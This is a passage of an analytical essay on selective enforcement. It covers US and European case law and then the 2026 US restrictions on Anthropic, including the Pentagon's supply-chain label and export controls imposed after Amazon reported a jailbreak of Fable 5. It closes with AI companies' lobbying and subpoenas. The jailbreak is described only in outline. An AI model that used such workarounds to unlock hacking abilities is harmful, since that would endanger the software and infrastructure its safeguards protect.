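Justice Alito agreed with the result but warned that any arrest is the first of its kind if you describe it in enough detail. He also pointed to surveillance video that showed Gonzalez taking the petition from the mayor's papers. His warning matters even more for new technology, because the Court itself thought that a lack of earlier arrests means most when the law is old and the conduct is familiar. The first prosecution under a two-year-old deepfake law is weak evidence of selective enforcement, since someone has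 to be prosecuted first.

Even showing that nobody has used a rule for decades may not be enough to prove selective enforcement. Priscilla Villarreal reports on the police in Laredo, Texas, for more than 100,000 followers on Facebook. In 2017 she asked an officer to confirm the names of a man who had killed himself and of someone involved in a fatal crash, and the officer did so. By her account, officials who disliked her reporting then spent months looking for a charge. They arrested her under a law against soliciting non-public information from an official for one's own benefit, and named popularity on Facebook as the benefit. The county had no documented earlier arrest under that law, which was 23 years old. A state judge found the law unconstitutionally vague.

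Villarreal still lost her suit for damages. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the officials had qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated clearly established rights. It reasoned that they could rely on a statute that no final state decision had struck down and on warrants from a magistrate. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. Sotomayor (2026) dissented in *Villarreal v. Alaniz*, arguing that officials can now arrest someone under such a law, decline to appeal when a trial judge strikes it down, and then cite the same law to avoid paying damages. The facts remain Villarreal's allegations, because no court held a trial on them.

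### Ulterior purpose in Europe

At the European Court of Human Rights, claimants who rely on Article 18 have to show that the authorities acted mainly for an ulterior purpose. They do not have to find similar people whom the authorities left alone, but they can invoke Article 18 only in combination with another Convention right.

*Merabishvili v. Georgia* shows what can persuade the European judges. The Georgian authorities arrested Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, in 2013. He said that officials secretly took him from his cell one night to the chief prosecutor, who wanted information about the former president. The government denied it, but the judges believed him. They accepted that the authorities originally had good reasons to detain him, but found that by the time of that meeting the main purpose of his detention was to get the information. They found a breach of Article 18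 by nine votes to eight, more than four years after his arrest.

A Georgian critic with one detailed story could therefore win in Strasbourg, while an American defendant with the same story might lose without evidence that similar people were not prosecuted. The European Court can also draw conclusions against a government that withholds evidence without a good reason, which puts some pressure on governments to disclose their files.

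### Who holds the evidence

The enforcer nearly always holds the evidence of selective enforcement. Its files contain the complaints it received, the violations it ignored and the messages in which officials discussed whom to pursue. Under *Armstrong*, American defendants need evidence about people whom prosecutors spared before a judge will grant access to the files that name those people. Gonzalez could get around this because indictments are public. But if an officer lets someone off with a warning, there may be no record at all.

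Outsiders can sometimes obtain evidence through a public-records request, as the Associated Press did with the Ferguson recordings, but many countries lack or ignore the laws that allow such requests. The ByLock defendants in Turkey could not get the raw data this way.

Enforcers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Their files name informants and people who turned out to be innocent, and a drone regulator that disclosed which violations it ignores would tell pilots which rules they can break without being punished. These reasons justify limiting who sees the files, but are less convincing as grounds for keeping them from everyone outside the agency.

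### Kinds of proof, from strongest to weakest

The order below is approximate, since a clear example of a weaker kind can outweigh a doubtful example of a stronger one.

| Kind of proof | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A recording or message that gives the forbidden reason | The Ferguson calls | The speaker may be passing on someone else's motive |
| A full record of similar people treated differently | The San Francisco laundry permits | A relevant difference that nobody recorded |
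| Known violators whom officials spared | A fake that police ignore when a minister shares it | Their violations may have been less serious |
| First use of an old rule, or use of a void one | Gonzalez's survey; Chin'ono's arrest | Unusual conduct, or an officer's mistake |
| A rule that fits its stated danger badly | The moving no-fly zones of 2026 | Careless drafting |
| Suspicious timing or hostile remarks | The threat to people filming agents, a day before that notice | Coincidence, or a speaker with no say in the decision |
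| Lopsided totals with no count of violators | The 24 defendants in *Armstrong* | Differences in visibility or in who offends |
| Benefit to the enforcer or its friends | American drone makers' gains from the listing of DJI | Nearly every decision benefits somebody |

American courts do not always follow this order. *Armstrong* left open whether a defendant with a prosecutor's direct admission would still have to find similar people who were not prosecuted. In *Gonzalez*, Justice Alito argued that evidence of an officer's state of mind should not count towards the *Nieves* exception. On his view, which no other justice joined, a survey of old indictments might qualify a critic for the exception, but an officer's recorded boast would not. He reasoned that claims about motive are easy to make and hard to disprove. Any driver with an anti-police bumper sticker could say an officer stopped him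 because of it. That is a good reason to distrust the driver's guess about the officer's motive, but a much weaker reason to disregard the officer's own recorded words.

Claimants without a recording usually combine several weaker kinds of proof. This works best when the pieces come from independent sources, such as a survey of old charges and an internal email. Timing, hostile remarks and benefit to the official are often not independent, because they all come from the same quarrel. A reporter who has spent a year exposing a mayor can show that he insulted her, that her arrest followed one of her articles and that he gained from her silence, even if he had nothing to do with the arrest.

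## Were the US restrictions on AI models in 2026 selective?

In 2026 the US government twice imposed restrictions on Anthropic that no American AI company had faced before. In late February the Pentagon announced that Anthropic was a risk to its supply chain, and in June the Commerce Department used export law to force the company's two strongest models offline. The government treated Anthropic's rival OpenAI more leniently. The evidence that officials acted for an improper reason is much stronger for the Pentagon's decision than for the Commerce Department's, partly because a lawsuit made the Pentagon's files public.

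### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. The terms for military users forbade using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

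In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on killing without human control and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also made the case in a long essay and a newspaper interview.

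The Pentagon had a reasonable point, since a military can't easily plan operations if a supplier can veto them. Joel Thayer, a lawyer quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that people accountable to voters, not companies, should set the terms of war. But the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

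On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Under that order, a company that made army boots could not have used Claude for its accounts.

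Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, afterwards wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision a day later. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also held the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

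### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
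| Ruling on the label | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems, and it had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon did not trust the company. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects.

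The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin did not believe this, because officials had accepted the same limits for two years and raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Hegseth's January order that all AI contracts allow any lawful use could explain why the Pentagon ended the relationship, but not why it tried to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work.

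The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing military AI during a war. The court's September opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential term, not for supporting AI regulation.

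The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The two courts seem to disagree about motive, though they may have been considering different speech. Lin relied on Anthropic's criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, while the D.C. Circuit majority's conclusion refers to Anthropic's support for regulation. Lin's view is more convincing, because the Pentagon's memo listed the press coverage among its reasons.

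The D.C. Circuit's reading would presumably also let the Pentagon apply the 2018 law to any AI company, because they all train new versions that behave differently from the old ones. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The majority could answer that Anthropic's refusal set it apart. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and Anthropic has not identified a supplier that refused the clause and avoided the label.

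On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin has ruled against the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth announced online.

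### An executive order that disclaims licensing

Relations had improved in April, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company considered it too dangerous for general release. It gave access first to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more, so they could fix their software before criminals gained similar tools. Government agencies began using Mythos too.

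*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the goodwill did not last. Anthropic sent officials a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and they approved it. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

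On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump feared this would slow innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design the tests. It gave the Commerce Department only an advisory role.

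The order also stated that nothing in its section on new models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause meant only that the order itself created no such power, though a company might have read it as a promise that it could release a model without permission. Departments could still use powers they already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department did so ten days later.

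### Amazon's report

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went to a limited group, but had stronger safeguards against hacking. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards.

Amazon reported the problem to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models (the most capable ones), including those from other labs.

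Amazon develops its own AI models, so it could have gained from a competitor's trouble. But it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it also stood to lose from a shutdown. Warning about every lab would have been an odd way for Jassy to hurt one competitor. This account of his warning comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may have wanted to present the company favourably. Even so, no public evidence shows that Jassy asked for export controls or expected them.

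Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputes that the flaw was that serious.

On Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The two sides disagree about what happened on the phone. A senior official accused the company of being reckless and not taking the request seriously. A source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, received no details and never refused to fix anything.

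Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 that afternoon. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. By ten that evening both models were offline everywhere.

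In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it came from a risk evaluation and named the department's AI testing centre, CAISI, as the body that makes them. Since the letter went out a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, the evaluation was either very quick or already under way. It could plausibly have started earlier, because the NSA had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

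### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for exports that previously required none. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. They often precede a public rule. Lutnick's letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

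The deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic's foreign engineers and a Canadian nurse in Ohio who asked Fable a question were therefore in the same legal position as a user in Beijing.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and even a very good check would not have protected it. If 100 million foreign nationals had tried to use the model and Anthropic had detected 99.9 percent of them, 100,000 would still have got through, and each could have been a violation. The only safe way to comply that evening was to disconnect everyone, including Americans.

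Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted this result and knew the letter would produce it. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security had improved. If that was the aim, the export rule was the quickest tool available. The rule fit the danger poorly, but that doesn't suggest hostility to Anthropic in particular, because officials would have had the same few tools to pause any other company's model.

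The legal basis was also uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation that lets officials require a licence for specific exports of technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The Harvard Law Review asks whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a question and receives a reply, since the model stays on the company's servers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He pointed out that courts have sometimes treated published code as protected speech. That argument is weaker for Fable than it was for Bernstein's encryption program, because Anthropic sells access to the model without publishing it.

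The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter does not require their formal sign-off, and that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through such a review. An exception for emergencies makes sense, because an attack could happen before four departments agreed on a text. But it also lets one department take a product off the market without convincing any other, and means that fewer people write down their reasons. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies rather than rules that apply to everyone.

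### The restoration and GPT-5.6

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a small group of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after what he called "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to actively look for and address security problems, among other things, DW reported. The company also trained a new safety filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but maintains that the technique had only given access to routine defensive work.

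Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said officials had asked for a limited launch instead of the open one he had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
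|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| How | A letter threatening penalties | A request |
| Who kept access | Nobody | Selected partners |
| Time until officials cleared it | 18 days | 12 days from the limited launch |

Formally, OpenAI could have refused, but the request was not very voluntary. It came from an agency that OpenAI had just seen shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon. Kessler later said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

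The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, a technology-policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result a licensing system in practice, though not in name. He imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other, though no one has reported anything like this. Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. In October, he was still asking which models the unpublished framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

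As long as the criteria remain secret, AI developers cannot know what would get them approval, just as Baltimore's steam-engine owners could not, and outsiders will find it hard to detect unequal treatment.

### Retaliation or security?

Most of the known facts about the June letter fit either explanation.

| Fact | If officials were retaliating | If officials feared an attack |
|---|---|---|
| The feud since February | It gave them a motive | They had still worked with Anthropic on Mythos in April |
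| Older rival models stayed on sale | They ignored the same ability elsewhere | Fable was built on a more dangerous model |
| They published no reasons | Their reasons were weak | Details of the jailbreak would help attackers |
| They lifted the controls after a fix | They had made their point | They had got what they asked for |
| They asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | They wanted to look even-handed | They had the same worry about a competitor |

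Anthropic's best evidence of unequal treatment concerns an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. If that is right, officials withdrew Anthropic's product for an ability that they tolerated in a competitor's.

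This comparison doesn't quite answer the government's concern, because it covers only what the demonstration achieved. Officials worried about what the jailbreak might unlock in a model whose full hacking abilities exceeded those of its rivals. A demonstration can achieve little and still show that a safeguard doesn't work. Anthropic replies that testers had not found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, and that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps. By its reasoning, recalling models over such gaps would mean recalling nearly all of them.

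The government's defenders often cite the request about GPT-5.6 first, and it shows that officials were willing to restrict OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of what they were thinking on 12 June. By the time OpenAI announced its limited launch, officials had spent two weeks answering critics who asked why only Anthropic had been affected, so even a government that had acted out of spite would have wanted to restrict a second company.

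The feud is some evidence that the restrictions were selective, but it is weak. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators, and the president had threatened the company in February with "the Full Power of the Presidency". But the June letter came from the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, and followed a warning that reached the Treasury. No known statement by Lutnick or Bessent links the letter to the feud. In the days after the shutdown, Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and that the problem should be easy to resolve.

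Officials had a security reason to single out Anthropic's model that had nothing to do with the company's politics, and accepting it doesn't require trusting the administration. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the controls were a strategic mistake, but they accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor a real advantage against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Anthropic had said much the same when it restricted the model's first version.

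On present evidence, fear of an attack is the more likely main reason for the June letter. Dislike of Anthropic may have affected how officials acted on that fear, for example by making them more willing to set a 90-minute deadline instead of spending a weekend examining the flaw. This is only a guess, because no other company had released a comparable model, and nobody knows how officials would have treated another company that had.

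Neither restriction was a reversal in the strict sense, because neither relied on laws aimed at the officials who used them. Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to keep out saboteurs and the export laws to control exporters. The Pentagon's case comes closest, because the Pentagon used its power against a company that was trying to limit what the Pentagon could do, but those limits were contract terms rather than a legal ban.

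### What record would decide it

Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's explanation because she had its files and their dates. Nearly every document supporting the designation was written after Hegseth announced it. The Commerce Department has released no comparable file for the June letter, which it withdrew after 18 days.

The risk evaluation that Kessler mentioned would be the most useful document. If CAISI completed it before the letter went out and tested rival models the same way, the retaliation theory would be much weaker. If the evaluation is dated 15 June or does not exist, the department would have the same problem as the Pentagon.

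An independent laboratory could also settle the technical dispute by giving the original version of Fable, GPT-5.5 and other models of that time the same hacking tasks, using the reported jailbreak where needed. Anthropic's complaint would be much stronger if the models performed about equally. If the jailbroken Fable completed attacks that the others could not, officials would have had a good reason to treat it differently. The laboratory could publish the scores without the jailbreak.

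A list of the other jailbreak reports that officials had received would come closest to the comparison that American courts usually require. If, for example, it showed that the government learned of six serious jailbreaks in the first half of 2026, two of them in Anthropic's models, and acted on only one, which was in an Anthropic model, the next step would be to ask how dangerous each of the six was. Without the list, neither Anthropic nor the government can show whether officials treated similar companies alike.

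Messages between the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department on 11 and 12 June would be the most direct evidence of motive. A message saying that the restrictions would teach Anthropic a lesson would be damning, even if the security concern was also sincere. If the messages didn't mention the Pentagon dispute, that would help the government, but it would be weaker evidence because officials who share a grudge don't need to write it down.

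Judging whether the Pentagon's own decision was selective requires OpenAI's contract, which is not available. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on some kind of "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre in a leaked memo. If the contract lets OpenAI forbid the same two uses, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it called a national security risk in Anthropic. If the contract allows every lawful use, the Pentagon treated Anthropic differently because Anthropic had given a different answer, and the remaining question is whether it punished Anthropic for the refusal or for the publicity.

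## Do AI companies shape restrictions to hurt competitors?

In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was accusing the company of frightening legislators into passing rules that smaller firms could not afford to follow. AI companies have faced this suspicion since 2023, when OpenAI asked Congress to license the industry. Critics more often complain that AI companies use their influence to avoid rules altogether. Either would be regulatory capture if it harmed the public, but only rules aimed at smaller firms would use restrictions to hurt competitors.

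### OpenAI's proposal for a licence

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke licences and would enforce safety standards. Altman added that new laws should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects.

Such a licence could still have protected OpenAI. Its GPT-4 model had come out two months earlier, and few companies, if any, had one as capable. If officials had set the threshold near GPT-4's level, each challenger, however small, would have needed a licence just as it caught up. But OpenAI would also have needed licences for its own later models.

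OpenAI's actions before and after the hearing suggest that it did not want this barrier very much. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials the previous year to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophes. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

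A company that expected a licence to keep rivals out would have had good reason to keep asking for one. Altman may have changed his mind, or followed Washington as it turned against regulation. Or he may never have expected Congress to act, in which case the proposal carried no risk for him and made OpenAI look responsible.

OpenAI came closer to asking for a restriction on a competitor in its March 2025 submission. The company called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-controlled, and proposed that countries wanting the easiest access to American chips should ban Chinese models that create security risks. DeepSeek had alarmed American companies that January with a cheap and capable open-weight model. OpenAI later said it wanted only to keep risky Chinese technology out of data centres that received American chips, not to stop people from using models like DeepSeek's. As with DJI's drones,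 the security concern was plausible and the companies raising it stood to gain.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing". A week later, Anthropic's chief executive published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers.

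A company may not want some of its customers to become competitors, so this reply does not settle much. Anthropic's record on two California bills is better evidence.

Anthropic at first asked legislators to amend SB 1047 by dropping a proposed new state regulator and limiting penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. It would hardly have asked them to drop the regulator if it had hoped to use one against its rivals. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024)). The governor vetoed the bill.

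In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California AI safety bill that followed one Governor Newsom had vetoed. It became law that September. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require anyone to get permission to release a model. Most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei welcomed the distinction between large and small companies, saying that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or even be accused of it (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Start-ups below the threshold avoid costs that Anthropic has to pay, so the law gives these smaller rivals a cost advantage.

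Anthropic could still gain against companies of its own size. When it endorsed SB 53, it noted that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. A large competitor that had published less would have to spend money to catch up, while Anthropic would pay little extra. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer suggests that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them. Such a motive would not make the bill a bad law, because its supporters also wanted careless companies to match careful ones.

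The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks left his White House post. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Sacks repeated his charge when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs or a model's capability. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

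Kahn sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, although they must follow food-safety and labour rules that big chains can probably meet more easily. Regulation and competition can therefore coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and losing one competitor does more harm in an industry that has only a handful. Sacks's worry about queues is also reasonable. In June 2026 OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance to release GPT-5.6 widely, even though no law required a licence.

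Sacks also has a financial interest, because he is a venture capitalist and start-ups may be worth more to their investors if they have fewer rules to follow. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations from companies that would profit if people believed them. That is a reason to check Sacks's claim against the bills, which do not support it well.

### Limits on open-weight models

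Exempting small companies does not resolve the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If somebody finds a jailbreak for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Ball points out that the developer of an open-weight model often cannot monitor how people use it, and cannot guarantee that they will leave its safeguards in place. A law that required every developer to monitor and recall its models could therefore ban open-weight models without mentioning them.

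Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from a ban on free models. Suppose a closed developer charges $10 for a task that any hosting company can perform with a free model for $2. If the free model is nearly as good, few customers will pay $10, but many might if the free model were banned.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying to capture AI regulation and warned that their campaign could end open research. Hassabis disagreed. LeCun also had a stake, because Meta was giving away its Llama models and wanted developers to build on them.

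Companies that release open models have also sought advantages. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act. The final Act exempts some of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted open-source exceptions in SB 1047. Yew and Judge add that Meta called Llama "open-source" although others disputed the label, and that a vague definition could let a company claim the lighter rules without being very open.

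A start-up can lobby for special treatment too. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned Mistral, a French developer. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, co-founded the company and lobbied for an AI Act provision that would have exempted it. If he had succeeded, the rule would have favoured a challenger over larger American competitors.

Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open-weight models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but he expected that this could change. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model strengthen the case for some limits. In August 2026 Amodei said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. The effect of such rules on open developers depends largely on how legislators define those risks. Most developers could continue as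 before if the rules restricted only models that can carry out serious attacks, but none could if every model had to be recallable.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has also put legal pressure on groups that campaign for restrictions on it. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing the company to stop its conversion into a more conventional company. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legally enforceable demands for evidence, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it.

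Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a small group that helped promote SB 53. In October 2025 he wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena also covered documents about SB 53, which legislators were still debating. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never responded.

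Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a critical collection of documents about OpenAI. He said OpenAI's subpoena demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom the group had discussed the company's restructuring. A reporter's source might reasonably stop talking if such a list could reach OpenAI's lawyers. Johnston also said that insurers had since declined to cover his organisation.

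Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was behind Encode because it had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

His explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's funding, since secret support from Musk would have been relevant to the lawsuit. It accounts less well for the questions about SB 53 and the demand for the Midas Project's contacts with journalists. Lawyers often ask for more than they need, so broad requests don't prove that OpenAI wanted to punish anyone. But even a request made in good faith can force a group with a few employees to hire a lawyer. OpenAI's internal messages about whom to subpoena, and why, would be the best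 evidence of its purpose.

OpenAI sought the subpoenas under the ordinary rules of civil litigation, not a law meant to restrain AI companies, so they were not a reversal in the strict sense. They are still relevant because a company that silences a rule's supporters may not need to lobby against the rule.

### Blocking rules or writing them against rivals

Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI companies want from American policy. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. Experts in 15 interviews said that companies influence which problems officials discuss, and those in 13 mentioned direct advocacy,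 such as private meetings and dinners.

The researchers did not interview anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. An insider might have known of plans that outsiders could not see, but would also have had reasons to conceal them. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, defined 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to retaliation against whistleblowers, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification for them was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. None of the ten most common mechanisms came from the group that covers companies' influence over their markets, which includes coercion of competitors.

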